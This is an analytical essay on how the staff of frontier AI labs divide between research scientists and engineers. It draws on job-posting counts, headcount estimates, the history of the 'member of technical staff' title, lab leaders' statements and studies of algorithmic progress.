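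Filings are more useful for showing how quickly a lab's staff mix could change. Fortune's *How Anthropic grew* (2025) put Anthropic at about 2,300 employees in December 2025. At least 3,000 of the 5,300 people there the following September, or 57%, must have joined since then, and more if anyone left. A separate estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), is consistent with this and puts employees' median time at the company at roughly nine months. A division between research and engineering that was accurate in 2025 may be out of date by the end of 2026.

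Even the totals for earlier years are uncertain. Fortune puts Anthropic at around 500 employees in late 2023, while Pasricha counted 300 during that year, up from 85 in January. Because outside estimates of total headcount can differ this much, any estimate of the split between research and engineering calls for considerable caution.

### What job postings count

Job postings are the only one of these sources that is public, frequent and available for several labs. The best-known count is by Denain and Hutcheson, who collected the openings at leading American labs in early March 2026. Go-to-market roles, meaning sales and the work that supports it, had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI:

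| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |

Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier figure for research, so their results do not show whether its share had risen or fallen.

Some of the sales roles have "engineer" in their titles. A forward deployed engineer, for example, works with a customer to fit a lab's models into the customer's own systems. Openings for people who help customers adopt AI grew from 5% to 11% of all openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. These openings account for six of the 14 percentage points by which sales' share grew at Anthropic, and six of the ten at OpenAI. Counting every job with "engineer" in its title would therefore show a shift toward engineering that comes from customer work, not from training models.

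Other counts differ, depending heavily on the categories used. The undated newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* describes a count in which one person had an AI coding agent sort the openings at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Sales, which here includes marketing, partnerships and engineers who work with customers, made up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Denain and Hutcheson's figures. By this count, OpenAI had only seven research openings, although it had ten named research teams.

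Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply a much larger number. They counted 21 chip design openings at OpenAI, which they put at 3% of its total. That implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research. Hiring may have picked up between the two counts, but much of the sevenfold difference is probably due to how they classified jobs. For example, one count could class a research engineer job as research because of its team, while the other classed it as engineering because of its duties.

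An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, gives a third count, from May 2026. It lists 195 sales openings at OpenAI, or 29%, close to Denain and Hutcheson's result, and 70 openings in model infrastructure, which would be about 10%. Together, the March and May counts suggest that OpenAI was advertising somewhat more jobs in infrastructure than in research. This evidence is thin, since two groups made the counts two months apart and may have categorized jobs differently.

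Google DeepMind stands out in the newsletter's count, with research making up 36% of its openings and sales only 6%. Most of the difference in sales arises because Google, which owns DeepMind, already has a sales force that sells DeepMind's models. If DeepMind had to hire its own salespeople and they made up 40% of its openings, research would fall to 23% even with the same number of research openings. That would still be nearly twice Anthropic's share in March, so DeepMind may have been looking for relatively more researchers, but the categories differ too much to be sure.

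### Why openings are not staff

A count of job openings depends on how long jobs stay open as well as how many people a lab hires, so jobs that are hard to fill are overrepresented. If a lab hires scientists and salespeople at the same rate, but fills a research job in 20 days and a sales job in 60, it will have three sales openings for every research opening on a typical day. Low figures for research could therefore mean that labs want few researchers, or that researchers are eager to join.

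Counts of job postings also don't show how many people a lab employs or will hire. Denain and Hutcheson note that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Labs tend to use general listings for roles that need many people and specific listings for unusual jobs, so unusual jobs may look more common than they are.

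Job postings miss some hires. The newsletter article mentions people who move between teams, join when a lab buys their company, or are recruited privately. Kabir refers to a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion, an offer unlikely to have begun with an application through a careers page. If labs recruit senior scientists privately more often than engineers, postings will understate research hiring. The article's author suggests that OpenAI might have only seven research openings because its teams are full, because it is hiring privately, or because it has finished most of its research and turned to products. The author thinks the 31 openings for product engineers favor the last explanation, but those openings would look the same if either of the others were true.

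Job openings also reflect the people a lab wants to add rather than its current staff. A lab with 500 scientists that needs 10 more will have fewer research openings than a lab with 20 that needs 30 more.

### What sales hiring does to the research share

Growth in sales openings lowers the research share of all openings even if the technical side of a company does not change. At Anthropic, non-sales jobs fell from 83% to 69% of openings in a year. If research had remained a constant share of those jobs, it would have fallen from 14.4% to 12% of all openings. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a fall from 8.0% to 7%. A falling research share is therefore not enough to show that engineers are replacing scientists.

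Similarly, a lab could hire scientists faster than ever while they became a smaller share of its staff. Suppose 30% of Anthropic's 2,300 employees in December 2025, or 690 people, were in research. Suppose the company then added 3,000 people in the proportions of the March openings, with 12% of them, or 360, in research. By September, research would have grown by half, to 1,050 people, but its share would have fallen from 30% to 20%. The 30% is invented, but the total headcounts are real.

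A comparison over time therefore needs a denominator that sales cannot affect. The natural choice is technical staff, meaning everyone who does research or engineering on the models and the systems behind them. If S is the number of scientists and E the number of engineers, the share that matters is

S / (S + E).

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the split. Excluding sales, research made up 17% of Anthropic's openings in March 2026 (12 out of 69) and 10% of OpenAI's (7 out of 72). These openings still include jobs for lawyers, recruiters, accountants and product managers, so research's share of technical openings must have been higher. If those other jobs made up a third of the non-sales openings, for example, research would be 26% of technical openings at Anthropic and 15% at OpenAI.

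These shares would still not measure the hours staff spend on each kind of work, and an analyst would have to read each description to sort postings with a shared title into research or engineering.

### What a lab builds for itself

Even a count of technical staff alone depends partly on which work a lab does itself, so it can change when the way models are made does not. In March 2026, OpenAI was designing its own chips and had 21 openings for that work. Anthropic was not designing chips and had no such openings, but it was hiring people to oversee the outside firms that design and build its data centers. The engineers who design Anthropic's chips and cooling systems work for other companies. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven for robotics, and both projects add engineers to its staff without adding to the labor behind its language models.

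Labs also differ in how they staff data work. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, but no dedicated openings of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Other labs also use human labelers on a large scale, but they tend to hire them through outside companies or advertise less openly.

Chinese startups are now bringing more engineering in-house, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Chinese startups have generally rented computing from larger firms, but MiniMax was advertising for people to help build its own data centers, Moonshot for someone to procure them, and DeepSeek for someone to operate one in Inner Mongolia. A company that moves from renting to building hires engineers to do work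 that a cloud provider's staff used to do, so its share of engineers rises, though the amount of engineering behind each model may stay the same.

Like Anthropic, ByteDance needs engineers for several makes of chip. It was looking for one specialist to speed up its models on Nvidia's chips and another who would ideally know the Chinese chip lines Ascend and Cambricon. Supporting several makes means writing and tuning much of the same software more than once.

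Wu and colleagues do not divide the 1,604 postings into research and engineering, and the job titles would make this difficult. DeepSeek, for example, advertised for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" to work on the software that surrounds a model when it acts as an agent. That title could be counted as either research or engineering. Sales jobs would also distort comparisons among the Chinese companies. DeepSeek had one sales opening out of 47, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the research teams at ByteDance and Alibaba may leave selling to their parent companies.

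The study's clearest finding about staff is that American labs asked for more experience than Chinese labs, with an average of 5.5 years in their technical openings compared with 1.6. Part of the gap comes from counting campus recruitment, which made up nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' engineering openings, as zero years. Among only the postings that state a figure, the Chinese average was still just 3.4. The averages do not separate engineers from scientists, so American labs could be looking for engineers who have already run large systems or, equally, for senior scientists.

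### Openings since coding agents spread

If coding agents were reducing the need for engineers, engineering openings should have fallen relative to research openings as the agents improved. If agents were making each engineer more valuable, engineering openings might have grown. There appears to be no public data series that could test this. Denain and Hutcheson's one-year comparison covers only sales and customer adoption, and the other counts each cover a single point in time and use different categories.

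Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25, 2026, that could be used to build such a series. Someone could sort the technical postings by a fixed rule and track the balance between research and engineering from month to month. Because the archive is daily, it should also show when each posting appeared and disappeared, which would help correct for jobs that stay open a long time.

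Even then, engineering openings could fall for several reasons. A lab might have finished building a data center, handed work to a supplier, or filled its teams the previous year. Anthropic more than doubled its staff in the ten months to September 2026, and a company that has just grown that much may need fewer new engineers whether or not agents write its code.

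## Why do many labs call everyone a "member of technical staff"?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the engineer who keeps a cluster running and the scientist who invents a training method may both have the title "member of technical staff", often regardless of seniority. People at both companies say the shared title is meant to keep researchers close to the code and give engineers a say in the research. The title is much older than either company.

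### From Bell Labs to OpenAI

The title comes from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Its use there predates the 1960s, the starting date given by the recruiting company Jack & Jill. Walter Brattain, one of the inventors of the transistor, joined the technical staff in 1929. Bell Labs gave the title to physicists and mathematicians as well as engineers.

Computing firms later adopted the title, usually with a rank attached. For *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, Dunham (2026) interviewed Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at the workforce data firm Revelio Labs who has studied the title's spread. At Oracle, for example, someone may be a senior or principal member of technical staff, and Salesforce, AMD and AT&T have similar systems. The AI labs use the title without a rank.

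OpenAI adopted the title early. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI already used it when he arrived. He believes it was co-founder Greg Brockman's idea. In Business Insider's 2016 article *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, Brockman named the research lab Xerox PARC as an inspiration for OpenAI's organization, though he was not talking about titles. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, uses the same title.

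### The labs' own reasons

In 2023 Brockman said that OpenAI did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to Business Insider's *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. He gives a possible justification in *It's time to become an ML engineer*, where he argues that great engineers can contribute as much to progress in machine learning as great researchers, because the field is fundamentally about creating and studying software systems.

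In 2017, when OpenAI had about 50 people, Brockman also worried that it would fall behind larger rivals, or end up like labs whose researchers tinkered with projects that nobody put to use. According to Jon Victor, a reporter at The Information, Brockman responded with a plan for researchers and engineers to build the Dota 2 program together. People at OpenAI evidently still thought of themselves as two groups, and Ziegler called himself a research engineer there a year later.

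McGrew, who gives the fullest account of the title's purpose, says it was meant to avoid the split between researchers and engineers at Google Brain, where many of OpenAI's early staff had worked. There, people with doctorates were researchers, while software engineers handled data and implementation. He thinks this damaged the research, because the researchers felt that writing such code was beneath them and so never understood how their ideas behaved in a real system. He contrasts them with Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, who wrote his own data-collection programs and studied the results closely to see what they made possible. The shared title also helped when OpenAI found that some of its best researchers, including Radford, had no doctorate.

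McGrew came to OpenAI from the software company Palantir, so his account of Google Brain is probably second-hand. Olsson's account of the freedom she had there doesn't contradict his, since engineers could have been free to do research even if researchers avoided engineering.

Anthropic went further in an older version of its careers page, *Join the team*, saying that the boundary between engineering and research had "dissolved with the advent of large models". As evidence, it pointed out that engineers had co-written all its papers, often as first author, and that research and engineering hires shared one title. The shared title is weak evidence, because the company chose it. Anthropic also still separated the two groups in hiring. It described its candidates' experience as "strongly bimodal", meaning that they fell into two clusters with few people in between, and it had designed its interviews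 accordingly. It advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do better in the interviews.

Anthropic's newer careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats that advice and still says that engineers do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering. It no longer has the sentences about the dissolved boundary and the single title. This may be just editing, since Anthropic was still hiring people under the title in 2026. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have a doctorate, so the rule that McGrew attributes to Google Brain would split them into two roughly equal groups, regardless of their skills.

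### Musk against LeCun

Elon Musk's company xAI chose a different single title, "engineer", in July 2025. After an employee, Aditya Gupta, posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to expand its reinforcement learning environments, Musk replied that the two words disguised a two-tier system of engineers and that xAI was dropping the distinction that day. In further posts that The American Bazaar quotes, he called "researcher" a relic of academia and a "pretentious, low-accountability term". He added that SpaceX did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all university laboratories combined, without using the word "researcher".

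Musk's argument is better than its tone suggests. If one group gets status for proposing ideas and another has to make them work, the first can do well even when its ideas fail. In a post, Gupta asked both groups to do the same job, so it is hard to see what the second title added apart from status. Status did matter to people; Huyen's job candidate, for instance, chose an employer because it offered the title of research scientist.

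The comparison with SpaceX is less convincing. Rocket engineers do original work, but they rely on established physics and usually learn fairly soon whether a design works. Someone looking for a new way to train models may not know for years whether one exists.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his reply on this difference. He wrote on LinkedIn that a company risks "killing breakthrough innovation" if it evaluates researchers and engineers by the same criteria, according to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*. He argued that breakthroughs need teams with a long horizon and few constraints from management and product development. In a separate post on X, he wrote that an engineer tries several solutions to a given problem and stops when one is good enough, while a scientist asks new questions, compares the possible answers and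 publishes them, using methods that can withstand criticism from other scientists.

The criteria used to review researchers affect which projects they choose. Suppose a researcher can either make one routine improvement every year or work on a project with a one-in-ten chance each year of producing something worth 50 routine improvements. The risky project is worth five times as much on average, but after three annual reviews, 73% of the people who chose it would not yet have succeeded (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). A manager who applied an engineer's standard of steady delivery would have given most of them low ratings, and their colleagues would learn to choose the routine work.

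LeCun also has an answer to the charge of low accountability. In his advice on running a research lab, reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2024), he warns against judging people mainly on short-term impact or simple measures such as publication counts, and he recommends shielding promising rogue projects from senior management. But he wants managers to be good at spotting bad work, because scientists often deceive themselves about their own results. He recommends publication partly because other researchers can help identify the good work.

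His historical examples support his argument about research better than any argument about titles. He cites Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as separate laboratories that produced major breakthroughs, but the title "member of technical staff" comes from Bell Labs. A lab can apparently protect long-term research while giving everyone the same title, if its managers know who is doing what and judge them accordingly. OpenAI, which also uses a single title, is a more recent example. McGrew says it began developing the idea of reasoning models in 2021, and it released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, after about three years of work on an uncertain idea.

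LeCun's objection therefore applies more strongly to xAI than to OpenAI or Anthropic. The title "engineer" suggests a standard for judging people, which "member of technical staff" does not. Who is right depends on how each lab reviews its people's work, which outsiders can't see.

### Separate titles and mixed cases

Not every lab has followed OpenAI. Google DeepMind still advertises separately for research scientists and research engineers, and Ai2's title "senior research engineer" includes both role and rank.

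Even the labs with a single title use the old names when they recruit. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertised one job under both names, on the team that shapes ChatGPT's personality. Both names share a salary range of $295,000 to $555,000 and a list of duties that includes researching personalization, building evaluations and training pipelines, and inventing post-training methods. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* also has both names in its heading, but its description is for a research engineer, whose work could include making the cluster more reliable for large jobs. Anthropic's *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* also includes a rank, since "staff" is a senior grade in software engineering.

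OpenAI also commonly uses separate job titles. In August 2026, the ten openings that had been on its job board longest included two for researchers, one for a research engineer, one for a data engineer and several for software engineers, according to FirstIn's tracker, *OpenAI hiring trends*. In an advertisement for a recruiter, OpenAI divides the people it wants to attract into AI researchers, research engineers and "technical scientists".

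*Member of Technical Staff (LLM Development)*, a job posting from Sakana AI in Tokyo, is unusually clear about how the two systems relate. It says the hire will be a member of technical staff in a capacity equivalent to a research engineer, which suggests that the company has other kinds of technical staff under the same title. The duties still mix engineering and research. Applicants must have run and debugged training jobs on several GPUs, and they must be able to turn vague problems into testable hypotheses and design experiments to settle them. Once hired, they lead the work in their own area and set its goals.

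A job posting can therefore say more about the work than the title the new employee later puts on a LinkedIn profile.

### Other motives

A vague title might make it harder for rivals to find and recruit a lab's best people. Lasn gives this as one of Anthropic's reasons in a personal blog post, *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained*, and Wilkie-Rogers raises it as a possibility. It is unlikely to be OpenAI's main reason, because the company's credits for GPT-4 named the people who led each part of the work. Anyone can also learn a good deal by reading individual profiles, as a study of OpenAI's sales staff shows.

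Marelich's *Decoding OpenAI's GTM organization* covers a related title, "member of GTM staff" (GTM stands for "go-to-market"). Marelich found 607 LinkedIn profiles with this kind of title in May 2026, removed the empty ones and people who didn't sell, then read the remaining 390 and sorted them by their actual work. They fell into at least nine functions. Account executives, who sell to customers, made up 43%, and engineers who help customers choose or deploy OpenAI's models made up 19% (73 people).

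Sales has no division between researchers and engineers, so Brockman's and McGrew's reasons can't explain why OpenAI uses the same form of title there. Part of the reason is probably that OpenAI generally prefers to hide rank and function. Wilkie-Rogers speculates that the labs want a culture in which people focus more on the shared product and less on themselves. He also knows that the labs want researchers to do engineering and engineers to do research, and a broad title lets their duties change without a new job description.

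The title hides differences in rank but doesn't remove them. Wilkie-Rogers understands from conversations with people at Anthropic that employees still have internal levels and pay bands. *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* repeats Business Insider's report on 2025 visa filings, which list pay for members of technical staff at $300,000 to $405,000 at Anthropic and $210,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI, where the top of the range is about two and a half times the bottom.

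Hiding rank may help the labs attract senior people. In March 2026 Anthropic hired Peter Bailis, who had been chief technology officer of the software company Workday since May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*, he joined as a member of technical staff to work on reinforcement learning engineering. Earlier that year, Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had given up his post as Anthropic's chief product officer for the same title. A former executive can take a hands-on job with this title without an obvious demotion. But Anthropic's rapidly rising valuation was another good reason to join, and neither case shows that the title made a difference.

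### What the title can show

The number of people in the United States with the title "member of technical staff" has grown by almost 50% since 2023, according to Revelio's data from job postings and LinkedIn profiles. Dunham reports that 30% of staff at OpenAI and 33% at Anthropic hold the title, compared with about 50% at Reflection and 75% at Thinking Machines Lab, both newer labs.

Some of this growth comes from hiring at labs that already used the title. If a third of Anthropic's staff held it throughout, the company would have added more than 1,400 holders as it grew from about 940 to 5,300 people in less than two years.

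The percentages also don't show which lab applies the title most widely, because they are shares of all staff. Hiring salespeople lowers them, just as it lowers the research share of job openings. This could explain the entire gap between Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI, so a lower percentage doesn't mean that a lab distinguishes more carefully between scientists and engineers.

The title has also spread to companies that do not train frontier models. Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares AI models, advertises for members of technical staff to do research, develop products and work with clients. It says many of its strongest people came from strategy consulting. A count of everyone with the title would include Artificial Analysis's technical staff as well as the people who build training systems at OpenAI.

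The title shows that a lab has decided not to distinguish publicly between scientists and engineers, though their jobs may or may not have merged. As a result, outsiders can't use the title to tell how many of each the lab employs. If a third of Anthropic's 5,300 people were members of technical staff, there would be about 1,750 of them, who could be 1,500 engineers and 250 scientists or the reverse.

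A policy like xAI's can be even more misleading. In a lab with 200 research scientists and 300 engineers, scientists are 40% of the two groups. If the lab renames them all members of technical staff, an analyst who relies on titles can no longer calculate that share. If it renames them all engineers, the analyst will find that the share has fallen to zero and may report a large shift to engineering, even though everyone is doing the same work as before.

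Separating researchers from engineers who share a title would require evidence about their duties. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses both duties and titles to classify job postings. Someone could also read the profiles of technical staff one by one, as Marelich did for sales. That would work for people who describe only cluster maintenance or only experiments on new methods, but many people at these labs do some of both, and their profiles rarely show how they divide their time.

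## Have engineers displaced scientists, or have the two jobs merged?

Suppose scientists fall from half of a lab's technical staff to a quarter over a few years. Displacement, addition or merger could explain the change. Displacement means the lab needs fewer scientists for a given output, for example because larger and better-run training brings gains that used to require new ideas. Addition means the lab keeps hiring scientists but hires engineers faster. Merger means the same people do both kinds of work, so their titles are a poor guide to how they spend their time.

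| | Scientists by title | Engineers by title | Research done, in full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Displacement | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Addition | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Merger | 50 | 150 | 100 |

In these invented numbers, scientists end up as 25% of the staff in all three cases, so the share alone does not distinguish them, though other signs might. If engineers were displacing scientists, labs would let scientists go without replacing them and would stop competing for them. If labs were adding engineers alongside scientists, both groups would grow and keep separate jobs. If the jobs were merging, people with either title would do some of each.

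A drop in the number of scientists needed for a given output is also an unreliable test of displacement. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold every year. Matching last year's model probably also takes fewer people of every kind. Displacement would require the number of scientists per model to fall faster than the number of engineers.

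The number of scientists probably has not fallen, at least at Anthropic. The company's total staff grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 30% of the staff were scientists at the start, their share would have had to drop below about 5% for their number to shrink. In March 2026, 12% of the company's openings were in research. Some of those may have been for research engineers, but a lab that was reducing its number of scientists would be unlikely to have advertised so many research jobs.

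### How researchers describe their work

The best evidence that the two jobs have merged comes from Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers. Owen (2024) reports in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* that they came up with ideas fairly quickly and spent much longer implementing them. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, and all eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that choosing a topic matters so much because a poor choice affects the whole project.

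Debugging can be a form of research. A researcher who tries a new network design may get a strange result, which could come from the design or from a mistake in the code. To find out which, the researcher forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it with a small experiment. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) describes this as a loop inside the main loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Sometimes the cause of the strange result answers the original question. One participant in the study expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex training method.

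Another participant gave a reason for keeping research and engineering together. People who write the code themselves for something nobody has done before see every decision it involves, and remembering those decisions helps them when something later goes wrong. McGrew made a similar point when he criticized researchers at Google Brain who left the code to others.

Nobody in the study recorded their hours, and Owen suggests measuring them as a next step. The participants' estimates varied widely. Asked about an AI system that could replace one component of a model with a more efficient version and test the result, one said it would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a months-long project. The claim that implementation takes most of the time is therefore based on participants' descriptions of their work. It fits Ziegler's estimate for OpenAI, which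 was also a guess.

The choice of participants also made the interviews more likely to show that the jobs had merged. Owen invited researchers and research engineers who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Only three participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs; two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one worked at a startup. Graduate students usually have no engineer to write code for them. An infrastructure engineer who never runs a machine-learning experiment would probably not have qualified. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people who do research also do a lot of engineering, but much weaker evidence that engineers generally do research.

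The work was most specialized where the experiments were largest. Only two participants described allocating machines and monitoring jobs as substantial tasks. One of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulted the cluster scheduler's documentation to submit them. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned such work. So scientists' and engineers' roles may have merged in designing and coding experiments, while running the cluster remains a separate job.

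Owen's two accounts differ on how much engineering senior people do. The shorter one says engineering remained a core part of the work in all eight cases, even for senior people. The fuller one says this was true in most cases, and that senior participants did less engineering as they moved into managing others. One participant said that most AI jobs now combine research and engineering whatever the title, and that people who do no engineering almost always manage those who do. Some senior scientists who appear to combine the two jobs may therefore be managing engineers without doing any engineering themselves.

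### A continuum of roles

Piskala makes the broadest case that the jobs have merged. In *The AI Roles Continuum* (January 2026), he argues that research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers now share most of their skills and differ mainly in emphasis. Amazon, for example, expects applied scientists both to design models and to work with engineers on the code that deploys them.

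The engineer Akihiro Matsukawa gives a good example of why one person might need to know both computer science and machine learning. Suppose training across many machines is slow because they spend too long pooling their gradients. A computer science solution is to send the numbers between machines faster. A machine learning solution is to update the model's parameters less often and correct statistically for the delay. Someone who knows only one of the two fields cannot judge which solution is better.

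Scientists and engineers can both understand networks and learning algorithms, however, and still do different work. Some of the old division remains in Piskala's own table of responsibilities, where publications are a scientist's main output and research engineers are sometimes co-authors. But research engineers often propose new algorithms, which the traditional definition reserves for scientists.

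Piskala relies on public job descriptions and limits his claims to 2024 and 2025. Anthropic has since dropped the line about a dissolved boundary, which is one of his main quotations. He says that blending the roles makes labs faster, but he did not measure whether labs with blended roles do better work.

His description of hiring offers less support for the idea of a shift toward engineers. A chart in the paper shows frontier labs with few openings, concentrated toward the research end of the range, and large technology companies and software firms with many more, concentrated toward engineering. He says labs most often hire scientists who can originate methods and research engineers who can turn those methods into large training runs. But he labels the chart "illustrative", and it does not plot actual counts of openings.

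A frontier lab can lean further toward research than a software firm does and still employ more engineers than scientists. Research's small share of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Piskala, who compares labs with other kinds of company. Those counts also include salespeople and lawyers, whom his scale leaves out.

### What high pay shows

Labs compete fiercely for individual researchers, which is evidence that engineers have not displaced them. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published in August 2026, a small group can command extraordinary pay and choose among employers. Noam Shazeer had just left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had left it for Anthropic. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one researcher a package worth more than $1 billion, roughly 2,500 times the top annual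 salary of $405,000 in Anthropic's web-crawler posting.

Pay on this scale shows how much a lab values one more such person, not how much of the labor such people do. If a lab pays 20 researchers $20 million a year each and 1,000 engineers $500,000 each, the researchers receive 44% of the pay but are only 2% of the people and, if everyone works the same hours, do 2% of the work hours.

Labs can afford such offers because a single good decision affects a very large budget. In the interview with Sutskever discussed below, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments. A researcher whose choices made $5 billion of experiments 1% more productive would be worth $50 million a year. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who gets 1% more useful work out of the same chips. High pay is therefore evidence that a few people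 greatly affect what a lab gets for its spending, and some of them may do so through engineering.

Pay also rises because labs hire from the same small pool, so recruiting a leading researcher deprives a rival of one. Axios reports that some researchers think they have limited time left to earn a premium for their expertise, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving models. That gives them good reason to ask for more now. Researchers also told Axios that, besides pay, they care about access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds.

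### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Patel that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked. In the age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, companies could rely on a model improving if they made it larger and trained it on more text. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk investment, whereas researchers might find nothing.

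Sutskever thinks the scaling recipe has limits because the supply of text is finite. He also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Since every company followed the same recipe, he said, there were now more companies than ideas. If he is right, people who can devise new methods should become relatively more valuable again.

Even in his account, engineering remains essential. He said research can be held back by a lack of ideas or by an inability to carry them out, which may require engineering as well as computing power. He argued that researchers can often show an idea works at modest scale. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, needed two GPUs. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to roughly two of today's GPUs.

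Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only gradually, as it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can show that an idea is promising, but someone still has to test it at scale to find out whether it beats the alternatives. DeepSeek's 8-bit training went through the same stages.

Sutskever also has a stake in the answer, because Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, and its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than scale. He argued that the rivals' advantage was smaller than it looked, because they use much of their computing to serve customers and need many engineers and salespeople for their products. His point about budgets is reasonable, and it also suggests why engineers would outnumber scientists at a product company even in an age of research.

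According to The Decoder (2025), he soon qualified the claim, saying that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His age of research is a forecast about where the next major advance will come from, so labs could keep adding engineers for years without contradicting it.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

A year later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave stronger evidence that research matters. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Meta planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3 in 2024, so these much more capable models used less than about 2.6 times as many.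 Something other than the amount of computing must account for most of the difference in capability.

Algorithmic progress is a broad term, however. Researchers usually estimate it by taking the total improvement, subtracting what extra computing explains, and crediting the rest to better methods or, as Epoch AI puts it, better software. The remainder can include a new network design, a cleaner collection of text or a better practice environment for reinforcement learning, regardless of who produced it.

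Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the whole period, better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. Data accounts for roughly two thirds of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

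Data engineers did not necessarily make two thirds of the progress. Some of the best recent filters use a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model, and developing one takes experiments as well as software. The study also used tiny models, the largest of which took 10¹⁹ operations to train, nearly four million times fewer than Llama 3. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think that better model recipes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, a benefit that a small-scale test would largely miss.

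A factor of 44 over six years is a factor of about 1.9 a year, far below Epoch AI's factor of six. The two figures measure different things, and Epoch AI's covers frontier models, including their post-training. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the recent gain came from sources Patel and Han did not test, such as reinforcement learning, unpublished methods and techniques that pay off only at scale.

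Some engineering doesn't count as algorithmic progress. Keeping chips busier lets a lab perform more operations in the same time, but estimates that measure computing in operations count the gain as extra computing. Other systems work does count because it makes a design that needs less computing practical, as DeepSeek's work on communication between machines did for V3.

Kaplan's statement therefore supports the importance of research more than that of people with the title of scientist. It also leaves plenty for engineers to do, since he calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and somebody has to keep it available for experiments. An outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress to algorithmic progress. It counts labor as only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside computing for experiments, and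 it counts engineering as only part of that labor.

### When labs were short of engineers

Some people at the labs have argued that engineering skill was scarcer than research skill. Jones (2021), in *AI safety needs great engineers*, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where he worked, and that several other safety organizations had told him the same. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers could run experiments on a real model instead of only predicting what might go wrong, but this took custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines. Few people in the field had learned to build such systems.

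Jones was recruiting for a field that had previously relied more on theory, so the shortage he described may not have extended to all of AI research. It was also a shortage of skill more than of interest. A commenter on his post quoted Redwood Research, another safety organization, which had received 500 applications for a training program with 30 places. Jones's standard was fairly high. He thought an applicant should be able to add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work.

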